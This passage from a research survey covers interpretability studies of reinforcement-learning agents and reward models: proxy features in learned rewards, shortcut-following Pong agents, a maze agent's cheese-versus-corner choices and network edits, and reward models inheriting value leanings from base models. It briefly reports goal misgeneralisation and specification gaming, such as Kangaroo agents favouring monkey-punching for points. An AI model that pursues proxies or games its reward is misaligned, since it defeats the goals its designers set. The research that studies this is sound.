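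Results for PPG complicate the claim that level information harms a policy. PPG regularly trains its actor to predict values. With separate networks, the actor's share of level information rose from 70.0% to 75.5%, yet PPG still generalised well. When the researchers varied how much data PPG used for this value training, performance improved only with large, diverse batches. They conclude that the actor benefits from information about value that holds across levels, even when level-specific information comes with it.

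The separate PPO network also outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters, so the gain did not come from size alone. The results cover a limited set of algorithms, and the researchers' versions of two of them differed from the published scores, with PPG about 10% higher on new levels and DCPG about 10% lower. A more important limitation for the question of proxies is that mutual information, like a probe, does not show which feature reveals the level or whether the value output depends on that feature.

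### Inspecting learned reward functions

A learned reward function may be easier to check than a critic, because it doesn't have to predict what the agent will do later. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, also expect it to be easier to understand than a policy, since a goal takes fewer words to describe than the actions that achieve it. In their example of what can go wrong, a system learns a reward function from a human driver whose dashboard brake light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The system learns to reward braking when the light is on, although the light has nothing to do with why the driver brakes. A policy trained on this reward would probably be unsafe.

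Michaud and colleagues began with a gridworld in which the agent earned 1 point for moving onto a goal block, placed at random in one of two corners. They trained a network to predict this reward from the images before and after each move. The true reward depends on both images, because the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent has covered it. A gradient map showed that the network's output depended almost entirely on the second image. Since the agent hides the goal by standing on it, they guessed that the network had learned the simpler rule of outputting 0 if a goal is visible and 1 if not.

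They tested this with images that never occurred in training. When the image contained no goal, the network output nearly 1, although the true reward was 0. When it contained two goals, one of them just reached, the network output nearly 0 instead of 1. When it contained many goals, the output was strongly negative. The network was thus responding to the absence of visible goals, a proxy that had matched the reward in training.

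In a world with two goals, agents trained on the same network's reward still did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The network output about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less at other times, so reaching a goal remained the best option. The learned reward would fail in a world containing an object that deletes all the goals, because an agent trained on it would go to that object.

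This exposes a general difficulty with inspecting reward functions. Some large changes in output make no difference to the best policy. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, the reward

$$R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

has the same best policy as $R$, because the added terms cancel from one step to the next over a run. A saliency map, which highlights whatever the output responds to, would show every feature that $\Phi$ depends on. Conversely, a tiny change that swaps the rewards of the best and second-best outcomes can change the policy completely. Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative, since they reveal important dependencies along with many irrelevant ones.

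They found something similar in Atari games by blurring small regions of the screen and recording how much the predicted reward changed. The prediction depended most on the ball's position in Breakout and on the score display in Seaquest. The Seaquest score changes when the agent earns a point, so the network could predict the reward from the changing digits alone. The Breakout score changes one step too late to be useful.

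When the researchers removed the score displays, the Breakout predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest predictions became much noisier. The maps had correctly predicted which output would change, but not how well an agent would learn. In Seaquest with the score visible, an agent trained on the learned reward scored 712, or 41% of the score of an agent trained on the true reward. Without the display, it scored 540, or 58% of the true-reward agent's score under the same conditions. The noisy predictions evidently still contained enough information about the true reward to be useful.

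These networks learned unintended rules even though they were trained on the true reward from an expert's play, which is an easier case than learning from noisy and biased human judgements. Integrated gradients was among the methods that performed poorly on Michaud and colleagues' networks, although the CoinRun group had got useful results by applying it to a hidden layer. Michaud and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and hand-made inputs to test them, and warn that this approach may miss problems.

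### Looking for a value estimate inside a policy

A PPO agent keeps only its policy after training, so an estimate of value inside the policy network would help show what the agent values. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for one in agents that played Pong against each other (*Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*). They trained probes on the activations of their main agent's policy and critic, which were separate networks.

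The probe was trained to find the value without labeled values, using an adapted form of contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a concept from pairs of inputs that must have opposite answers. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the same moment has opposite values for the two players. The probe therefore has to give opposite outputs for the two players' views, and a second term in its loss stops it from outputting 0 for everything.

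In late layers of the critic, the probe sometimes found a direction that resembled value. In earlier layers and in the policy network, it found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both of these also reverse when the view switches from one player to the other, so they meet the probe's requirement as well as value does, and they are more prominent in the activations. The probe settles on the more salient feature, much as the network did with the coin and the wall.

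Probes trained on the critic's outputs could recover value from the policy network. As with any probe, this does not show that the policy uses the information, and the probe may have computed an approximate value from the ball's position. The agent was also difficult to study because its critic rated most positions as roughly even until the ball had passed the paddle, which left little variation in value to find.

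Dumas and colleagues describe the project as an initial exploration and did not measure how closely their probes matched the critic or the actual returns. A reader suggested artificial test frames in which the paddle misses the ball by increasing distances, to see whether the probe's output changes as expected reward should. These frames could help separate value from the side the ball is on, because the agent's prospects could get worse while the ball stayed on the same side.

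## Tests of what a trained policy pursues

A policy's actions are harder to interpret than a critic's output, because one action can serve many goals. To find out what a trained agent pursues, researchers change either the game or the activations inside the agent's network, then watch how it plays.

### Pong and the opponent's paddle

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down at opposite edges of the screen to return a ball. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the final margin lies between −21 and 21. A simple rule in the game's code controls the paddle of the agent's opponent, moving it up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below.

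In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) describe a shortcut they discovered in Pong while building agents whose decisions people can read. The agents, called SCoBots, receive a list of objects instead of pixels. Fixed functions compute relations between the objects, such as vertical distance, and a decision tree picks an action from those relations. When the researchers read the tree, they found that it compared the height of the agent's paddle with that of the opponent's and largely ignored the ball.

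They then measured how closely the opponent's paddle follows the ball. Over 100,000 frames, sampled every tenth frame, the correlation between the two heights was 0.996. The playing area is about 156 pixels high. If the ball's height is spread evenly over that range, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels, and an estimate based on the opponent's paddle has a typical error of

$$45\times\sqrt{1-0.996^2}\approx4\ \text{pixels}$$

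The agent's own paddle is 16 pixels high, so centring it on this estimate usually catches the ball. The opponent's paddle may be a more reliable indicator than the ball itself, because the ball flickers on screen.

To test for this dependence, the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible while it kept playing. In the ordinary game, their pixel-based PPO agents won by 16.4 points on average and their unguided SCoBots by 17.2. With the paddle hidden, both did about as badly as random play, and DQN agents suffered similar drops. Importance maps of the pixel-based agents had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which suggested that the agents were watching the ball. The agents may have used the ball for something, such as timing, but the maps could not show which object determined where they moved. Attribution maps of value functions have the same weakness.

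Hiding a paddle also produces a screen unlike any in training, which could cause some of the failure by itself. A second change avoids this problem. In the "lazy enemy" version, the opponent's paddle stays visible but stands still from the moment it returns the ball until the agent has hit it back. Every object looks as it did in training, and only the link between paddle and ball is broken. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, reported these average margins:

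| Player | Ordinary game | Lazy enemy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO trained on the ordinary game | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| PPO trained on the lazy-enemy game | – | 18.1 |
| People | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random play | – | −20.1 |

Agents trained on the lazy-enemy game won by 18.1 points, so that game is no harder to learn. The same algorithm can therefore learn to play without the shortcut, but training on the ordinary game did little to encourage this. The first group of agents still did better than random play, so they kept some ability to return the ball.

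Knowing about the shortcut made it easy to prevent. New SCoBots trained without the opponent in their list of objects could play both the ordinary game and the version with the hidden paddle. An extra reward for keeping level with the ball also produced agents that did not rely on the opponent.

An object list alone does not solve the problem because, as Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle remain just as correlated when the agent receives them as numbers. Their own program, which recovers a game's rules by fitting formulas to the game's memory, made a similar mistake. It produced the rule that the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed, because this was simpler than the true rule and matched the vast majority of the recorded play. One remedy they propose is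 to change the ball's speed directly and see whether the rule for the paddle still holds.

### Simplified versions of other Atari games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to 17 Atari games. Most of the changes make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. Added difficulty could explain why an agent does worse in a changed game, but that is much less plausible if people do better in it.

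To check that the changes were simplifications, the researchers recruited about 130 people online and assigned each one of 15 games. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, each person played the original game and then a changed version. Scores were clearly higher on the changed version in 13 games. They were slightly lower in Bank Heist and fell more in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze layout and the players may have been tired.

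The agents had trained only on the original games. In Pong, five of the six types of pixel-based agent went from winning to losing heavily against the lazy enemy:

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Lazy enemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN (a variant of DQN) | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN (a variant of DQN) | 19 | −18 |
| C51 (predicts the distribution of returns) | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA (an actor-critic method for large-scale training) | 9 | 6 |

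IMPALA was the exception in Pong, but it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other agents generally lost more. IMPALA differs from the DQN family in both its network and its training method, so the comparison doesn't show which difference made it more robust.

Object-based agents coped better with some changes. Recolouring an object hardly affected them, and SCoBots lost less than 30% of their performance in 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to how the games work still caused large drops in performance for every type of object-based agent, as one would expect from Dillies and colleagues' argument.

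Blüml and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence that agents consistently learn shortcuts. Their results support this best in Pong, where the researchers broke one specific correlation and had independent evidence that agents used it. Other drops are harder to interpret, because a change that is trivial for a person may not be trivial for a network. In Boxing, all six types of pixel-based agent scored between 77 and 99 in the original game. When the researchers coloured the agent's boxer red, the scores fell to between −7 and −1, about the level of random play. The networks may have failed to recognise the boxer they controlled. Relying on a fixed appearance is a kind of shortcut, but it isn't evidence that the agents were trying to do anything other than win.

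In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. When the researchers stopped all the cars, four of the six agents scored about zero, although crossing had become easier. These agents may have been waiting for traffic that never moved, or they may have got stuck behind a parked car. It is impossible to tell which from the score alone, and neither explanation implies that the agents were trying to get somewhere else.

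### Cues and pursued features

The Pong agents' policies track the opponent's paddle under the definition used for value signals, because changing the paddle changes the agents' actions. But a policy can track a feature either because it uses the feature as a cue to locate or predict something else, or because it pursues the feature, choosing actions that reach it or bring it about. For example, a hiker who follows painted marks to a mountain hut is using the marks as cues. She will get lost if someone moves them, even though she never wanted to visit them.

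The lazy-enemy game does not settle whether the agent uses the opponent's paddle as a cue to the ball's position or wants to match the paddle's height for its own sake. In either case, the agent would move to the same place and miss the same balls. Dillies and colleagues describe the paddle as the agent's estimate of the ball's position. This is the natural interpretation, because matching the opponent's height earns no reward unless it helps the agent hit the ball. Delfosse and colleagues, however, treat the shortcut as a case of goal misgeneralisation, which they call goal misalignment.

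The two interpretations imply different behavior in an agent that can also locate the ball without relying on the paddle. If the paddle is only a cue, the agent should stop following it whenever the ball is somewhere else. If the agent pursues alignment with the paddle, it should keep matching the paddle even when it misses balls it could have returned. To run this test, researchers would first have to show that the agent can use the ball's position, which the failing agents apparently could not. For a network that turns screens directly into moves and never uses the ball's position, there may be no fact about which interpretation is correct.

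The same question arises with the end wall in CoinRun, since an agent might run to the wall because it expects a coin there. A detour test can help answer it. The experimenter puts the agent in a new situation with several features that accompanied reward in training, arranged so that heading for one takes the agent away from another. If the agent makes a detour to reach one feature and gives up or delays reaching another, it must value the first to some degree, since it would otherwise have no reason to make the detour.

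Varying the length of the detour gives an idea of how much the agent values each feature. Suppose that a planning agent discounts later results by a factor $\gamma$ per step and can reach either a coin, $d_c$ steps away, or a wall, $d_w$ steps away in the other direction. It is indifferent between them when

$$v_c\,\gamma^{d_c}=v_w\,\gamma^{d_w},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{v_c}{v_w}=\gamma^{\,d_w-d_c}$$

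If $\gamma=0.99$ and the agent chooses the coin at 20 steps as often as the wall at five, it values the coin about 1.16 times as much as the wall. The preference scores that Brown and Young fitted to choices between pairs of objects also rank what an agent values, but they do not measure the preference in steps the agent will walk.

A detour can also mislead. The experimenter needs a baseline for accidental contact, such as the invisible coin that Langosco and colleagues used. An agent may also go to the wall because it expects a coin there, so the coin should be in plain view and the experimenter should know that the agent recognises it. Moving an object closer may change more than how hard it is to reach, and a study of a maze-solving agent found evidence of this.

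### How the maze agent chooses between cheese and corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the maze-solving agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In this agent's training mazes, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares at the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the corner, and occasionally to neither.

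These mazes contain no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. In many of them, the routes to the cheese and to the corner are the same at first and then split at a junction, which the researchers call the decision square. There the agent has to move away from one to approach the other, as in a detour test. The researchers ran the agent in 10,000 mazes, then discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese in the training region, which left 5,239.

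They predicted the outcome with logistic regression, using three distances:

$$P(\text{agent reaches cheese})=\sigma(\beta_0+\beta_1d_1+\beta_2d_2+\beta_3d_3)$$

Here $d_1$ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, $d_2$ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and $d_3$ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. On mazes not used for fitting, the predictions were right 82.4% of the time. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would have been right that often. Predicting from the three distances therefore gave about 38% fewer errors than always guessing "cheese".

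Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. The regression shows that the choice depends on the layout, but it does not by itself rule out a planner with one fixed set of values. If such a planner valued both the cheese and the corner and preferred short routes, the distances would predict its choices too.

The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even when the researchers controlled for the number of steps. If cheese is two squares away behind a wall but 20 steps away along the corridors, a planner that counts steps would treat it like any other cheese 20 steps away. The agent is more likely to go for it than for cheese that takes as many steps to reach but is farther away in a straight line. Seeing cheese nearby seems to activate the tendency to approach it, which resembles the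 context-dependent influences described by shard theory. The researchers found mostly consistent results in more than a dozen other networks, each trained with a different region for the cheese, but all had the same design and learned the same kind of task.

More generally, if an experimenter running a detour test moves an object closer and the agent switches to it, the cause may be the shorter route or the stronger visual signal. In a maze, the experimenter can separate the two by lengthening the corridor while leaving the object where it is.

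### Editing the maze agent's network

The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through, it represents the maze in 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found 11 with high activations at the cheese's location. When they moved the cheese, the high activations moved with it.

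Such a correlation does not show that the policy uses the channels. To test whether it does, the researchers ran the network on a second maze and copied the 11 channels' activations into its run on the first. If the channels affect the policy only by indicating where the cheese is, copying their activations should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in different places, the agent should act as if the cheese had moved.

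Across 200 mazes, copying from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The difference shows that the channels influence the policy largely through the location of the cheese, and the 11% indicates that they also carry other information that affects the policy. Even a complete set of cheese channels would not raise the 40% to 100%, because moving the cheese often leaves the best turn unchanged.

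The researchers could also redirect the agent without a second maze. They set a single activation in channel 55 to a high value at a location of their choice, and the agent then often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The agent's tendency to head for the top right corner evidently survived the edit, because the edit worked less well the farther the chosen location was from the route to that corner, and the agent sometimes ignored the false cheese just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

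To measure how well redirection works, the researchers took the direct path from the start to each square and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions along it:

$$\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)^{1/n}$$

In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647 over all squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. If the probability were the same at every step, the agent would have a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance, respectively, of completing a ten-step path without a wrong move. The agent could still reach the target after a wrong turn, so these percentages understate how often the edit brings it there.

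Placing real cheese on the target square redirected the agent more reliably than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese that they did not find. This would match the CoinRun study, in which removing the buzzsaw direction made the agent only partly blind to buzzsaws. But a single high value in each channel is also a crude imitation of the pattern that real cheese produces, so the agent might respond less to it even if the 11 channels were the only ones that mattered. Copied activations are more realistic, so comparing their effect with the effect of moving the cheese in the same mazes would give a better estimate of how much the 11 channels contribute.

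Another edit helps to show what the activations at this layer represent. The researchers recorded all the activations with and without the cheese present, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the agent moved through the maze made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding the vector did not make it much more likely to do so. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

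Adding the cheese vector did not strengthen the agent's attraction to cheese, as it should have if the vector represented how much the agent wants cheese, unless the attraction was already as strong as it could get. Mini and colleagues find that subtracting the vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese at that location from the network. The vector therefore seems to represent where the cheese is, and later layers turn this information into movement. The edits to channel 55 support the same view. They also suggest that the agent pursues the cheese itself rather than using it as a cue to something else, since it walks to the marked location. The experiments do not show how the network determines that cheese is worth approaching, or what makes it choose the corner instead.

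### Lack of skill or a different goal

Changing a game can make an agent's lack of skill look like a different goal. In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who must climb to the top of the screen to reach her joey while monkeys attack her. Punching the monkeys also earns points. For the *HackAtari* tests, Delfosse and colleagues removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts. The PPO agents' average score fell from 1,838 to zero, while people's average rose from 2,344 to 12,200. The agents' score could suggest that they aimed to punch monkeys rather than reach the joey, even if they only lacked the skill to reach it.

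However, agents trained in the safe version from the start also scored zero, as did random play. PPO had never found the route to the joey in 10 million frames of training. The test therefore could not show whether the original agents would have preferred the joey to the monkeys, because they had apparently never learned to reach the joey. According to Delfosse and colleagues, fighting monkeys also earns more in total than climbing, so fighting would be specification gaming, not goal misgeneralisation, even in an agent that could climb. With an added reward for progress towards the joey, their guided SCoBots completed the level.

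The maze agent is a clearer case of competing goals than the CoinRun agents. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes with a decision square, so it can recognise cheese and find its way there. A run that ends at the corner is therefore unlikely to result from an inability to solve mazes, although a run that ends at neither place might. The CoinRun agents show part of the necessary skill when they get past the pits and enemies to reach the wall, but this does not show that they can recognise a coin.

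Retraining an agent on the changed game, as in the Pong experiment, shows that the task can be learned, but not that the original agent already had the skill. To test for the skill, the experimenter can give the original agent a trial in which nothing competes with the intended goal. In the coin game, this could be a level with a coin in the middle and no end wall in sight, where collecting the coin requires a jump the agent would not otherwise make. If the agent collects this coin but leaves a similar one behind when the wall is in view, it has the skill and prefers the wall. If it misses the coin in both levels, the experiment has not tested its preference.

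## How the base model shapes a language reward model

The game-playing agents described so far started from random weights, so they developed everything they favour while learning to earn reward. A language reward model starts from a base model already trained to predict an enormous amount of text, which engineers then adapt with a comparatively small set of human preferences. Two reward models trained on the same preferences can therefore differ because their base models differ.

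### From language model to reward model

At each position in a text, a language model computes a vector of activations $h$. Its output layer has a weight vector $u_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the probability that $v$ comes next after a text $x$ is

$$\pi(v\mid x)=\frac{e^{u_v\cdot h(x)}}{\sum_{v'}e^{u_{v'}\cdot h(x)}}$$

To make a reward model, engineers replace this layer with one that applies a single weight vector $w$ to the activations $h(x,y)$ at the last token of the response $y$. This gives the linear score $r=w\cdot h+b$ described earlier, with features from a pretrained language model.

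The reward-model loss introduced earlier comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a method of ranking from paired comparisons that dates from 1952. In this model, a person prefers response $y_c$ to response $y_r$ with probability

$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

So a response that scores two points higher should win 88% of comparisons. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss.

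A gradient step moves $w$ along the difference between the two responses' activations, $h(x,y_c)-h(x,y_r)$. At the start of training, these activations come from the base model, so the preferences can move $w$ only along differences that the base model already encodes. Training usually updates the earlier layers too, which can form new features.

The features can also determine how a reward model scores text that the preference data never covered. Suppose two reward models, built on different base models, both learn to score helpful answers above unhelpful ones, and $w$ points in the direction of helpfulness in each. No pair in the data involves the words "love" or "freedom". If the first base model's activations for "love" lie further along that direction than its activations for "freedom", and the second's are the other way round, the first reward model will score "love" higher and the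 second will score "freedom" higher, even though both rank every training pair correctly.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences directly, using a method they call exhaustive token search. They gave each reward model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer. The vocabulary had about 256,000 tokens for reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. Scoring every token is certain to find the high-scoring ones, some of which a search based on sampled answers could miss.

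They applied it to ten reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard. The choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how differently the reward models ranked tokens. One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured this with a psychology dictionary that lists words for two broad kinds of concern. Agency words, such as "success" and "ability", are about achieving individual goals, and communion words, such as "family" and "friendship", are about forming and keeping relationships. Many entries are stems, which the researchers completed by hand because automatic completion of "win" would have included "winter". The ten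 reward models scored nouns from the dictionary on 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, both differences reversed. A reward model might score certain words highly whatever the prompt. For example, the 2025 study found that reward models overvalue frequent tokens. But that kind of bias would raise a word's rank on both sets of prompts, so it alone would not explain the reversal.

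A second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, gave less consistent results. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care reversed on the negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may have little to do with what the models rate as good.

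The agency and communion differences had a Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the ranks followed normal distributions, a value of 0.4 would mean that a randomly chosen result from the favoured group would rank above one from the other group about 61% of the time, so the two families overlap considerably. The preferences are also relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

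These ten models differ in more than their base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama-based models has more than 8 billion, and their developers used different data and training methods. The argument that the base model is the cause therefore depends on two further kinds of evidence.

### The same split before preference training

If reward models inherit the difference, the language models they are built from should show it too. Christian and colleagues gave the 54 prompts to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and compared the probabilities of 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern again reversed on the negative prompts. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions showed this difference, so it predates instruction training.

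They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. When engineers train a language model on a reward, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_1$. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi_1$, and the best policy is

$$\pi_2(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

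where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. So for almost any two language models, the difference in log-probability is an implicit reward that would turn the first model into the second, even if neither was trained from the other.

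In practice, the raw difference gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever output. If a meaningless token has probability $10^{-12}$ in one model and $10^{-9}$ in the other, its log-ratio is 6.9, whereas a word that goes from 10% to 50% has a log-ratio of only 1.6. The researchers therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities $p$ and $q$:

$$\tfrac12(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

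The word now scores 0.48 and the meaningless token scores practically zero. As a check, the measure was applied to a copy of Gemma trained to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience", and those ten words were the highest-scoring tokens.

Among about 85,500 tokens scored for the step from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest, a formatting mark scored lowest, and "Love" scored second lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size. This comparison used a single prompt, but the measure included no criterion for agency or communion.

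### Training on identical preferences

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same data and training settings for both. The datasets were Skywork, with about 77,000 preference pairs, and subsets of Unified Feedback with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small correction to each chosen weight matrix instead of the whole matrix, and saved a snapshot every 1,000 steps.

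On the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest in the first snapshot, taken after each had processed about 16,000 pairs. It narrowed over the next few snapshots and levelled off about a third of the way through training, but did not close. The largest changes in word rank brought the two models closer together. The Gemma-based model raised "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based one raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy".

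The gap at the end of training shrank as the number of pairs grew, although more training on the same data had not helped. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs, and the source of the data made little difference. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), some public reward models used fewer pairs than that, such as a widely downloaded Skywork model with 80,000, while InternLM2-7B-Reward used more than 2.4 million.

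The 100,000 figure does not apply to other base models. In an exploratory run with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, the reward model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. Its gap to the others did not narrow during training on Skywork, and it remained after about 100,000 pairs of Unified Feedback.

Two public reward models, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama, still had strikingly different preferences after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. But their developers used an unusual method that kept each base model's output layer and added a penalty to preserve its ability to generate text, which may also preserve its preferences. The result shows that a large dataset does not guarantee convergence, but it is poor evidence about how much data the standard method needs.

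These results have several other limits. Christian and colleagues used one prompt and one-word answers to test the reward models they trained, while reward models normally score whole paragraphs. The 2025 study partly eases this concern, because it found similar patterns when it searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens. Ranks also don't show how far apart two words' rewards are. The trained models had only 2 or 3 billion parameters, and the researchers plot one model for each combination of base model and data. In the maze experiments of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, a new random seed could reverse an agent's preference, so repeated runs would make the 100,000-pair estimate more trustworthy. The base models all date from 2024, and newer families may have different leanings or none.

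No one knows how the preference gets from the base model into the score, either. The reward head is new and inherits nothing from the base model, so the cause must lie in the activations it receives. The example with "love" and "freedom" describes one way this could happen. To test it, researchers could measure how far each base model's activations for agency and communion words lie along the direction $w$ that its reward model learns. They could then remove that component and see whether the gap disappears.

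*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), a paper from another group, examines faults such as length bias, which the next section discusses, in five reward models. Three of the models came from the same Skywork training pipeline but had different base models, two from the Qwen3 family and one from Llama 3.1. The direction and strength of length bias varied considerably between reward models. This supports the general idea that reward models from similar training can differ, but not the specific result about agency and communion, which the paper did not test.

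### A proxy or a harmless prior

If people never expressed a preference between "love" and "freedom", a reward model could rank them in either order and still fit the data. The base model would then supply a prior, or default ranking. A proxy, by contrast, must accompany the intended goal in training, as warm language might. If people preferred helpful answers and those answers also tended to be warm, a reward model could come to reward warmth itself. This would be more likely if the base model encoded warmth strongly, because gradient training favours features with large activations.

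There is evidence for both readings. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that the chosen and rejected responses in two widely used preference datasets took nearly the same positions on contested topics such as immigration. Most pairs differed in style, such as tone or length. Such data leave a reward model's values largely undetermined. However, the Llama- and Gemma-based reward models moved towards each other during training, which suggests that their data contained some information about agency and communion. If so, the remaining gap between them would partly be a failure to learn that information.

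A direct test would use some pairs in which people chose an agentic answer over a communal one, and others in which they chose the communal answer. If each reward model made more errors on the pairs that went against its base model's preference, that preference would be overriding the evidence from human choices. If the reward models disagreed with each other only where people were divided, the preference would be acting as a prior. The published rankings do not show which is true, because they compare the reward models with each other and not with the people whose choices trained them.

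Even a prior can have large effects once a policy trains on the score. By the formula for the best policy, a reward difference of $\delta$ between two responses multiplies their odds by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, a bonus of 0.1 for the more communal one makes it 7.4 times as likely when $\beta=0.05$, but only 1.1 times as likely when $\beta=1$. The starting policy also has preferences, which can add to this effect if the policy and the reward model come from the same family.

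### Effects on the trained language model

Christian and colleagues did not use their reward models to train language models, so the effect on a finished assistant is an inference. Experiments on language models give some idea of how large the effect might be.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied how models balance honesty against kindness. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately gives it between one and five stars, and the model must choose what the speaker would say from eight options such as "not amazing". The researchers fitted a model of polite speech from cognitive science, in which the value of a remark $u$ is

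$$U(u)=\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}(u)+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}(u)+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

The three terms stand for conveying the true opinion, making the listener feel good, and appearing to balance the two in a certain way. That balance, $\varphi$, ranges from 0 (pure kindness) to 1 (pure information).

They trained two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on two preference datasets with two methods, for a total of eight runs. The methods were PPO with a reward model and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the implicit reward and so needs no separate reward model. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The dataset that emphasised harmlessness led to more weight on kindness. But Qwen put more weight on information than Llama throughout, and the two did not converge. This matches the pattern in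 reward models, although these runs measured the language models' own answers.

In all four PPO runs, $\varphi$ ended near 0.7, whereas under DPO it approached 1 for Qwen and stayed more balanced for Llama. The PPO runs all used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3 and could have drawn the different policies towards its own preference. But the other weights did not converge in this way, and Murthy and colleagues never varied the reward model, so PPO itself could be responsible. Repeating the runs with a Gemma-based reward model trained on the same preferences would distinguish the two explanations.

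A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model can also keep the reward model's preferences from reaching the policy. Bhatia and colleagues made artificial preference data in which the chosen response always supported a position, or always opposed it. In both cases, PPO barely changed a Llama model's stance on immigration. They attribute this to the penalty, and a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. When the penalty is strong, the policy keeps the values from its own pretraining and fine-tuning.

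### Removing an inherited preference

Balanced preference data might seem an obvious remedy, but their effect depends on the training method. Suppose people choose answer $a$ over answer $b$ in a share $p$ of comparisons. An explicit reward model fits this best when $\sigma(r_a-r_b)=p$, so with $p=0.5$ it learns to score the two equally, whatever its base model preferred. For DPO, with the starting model as its reference, the best fit is

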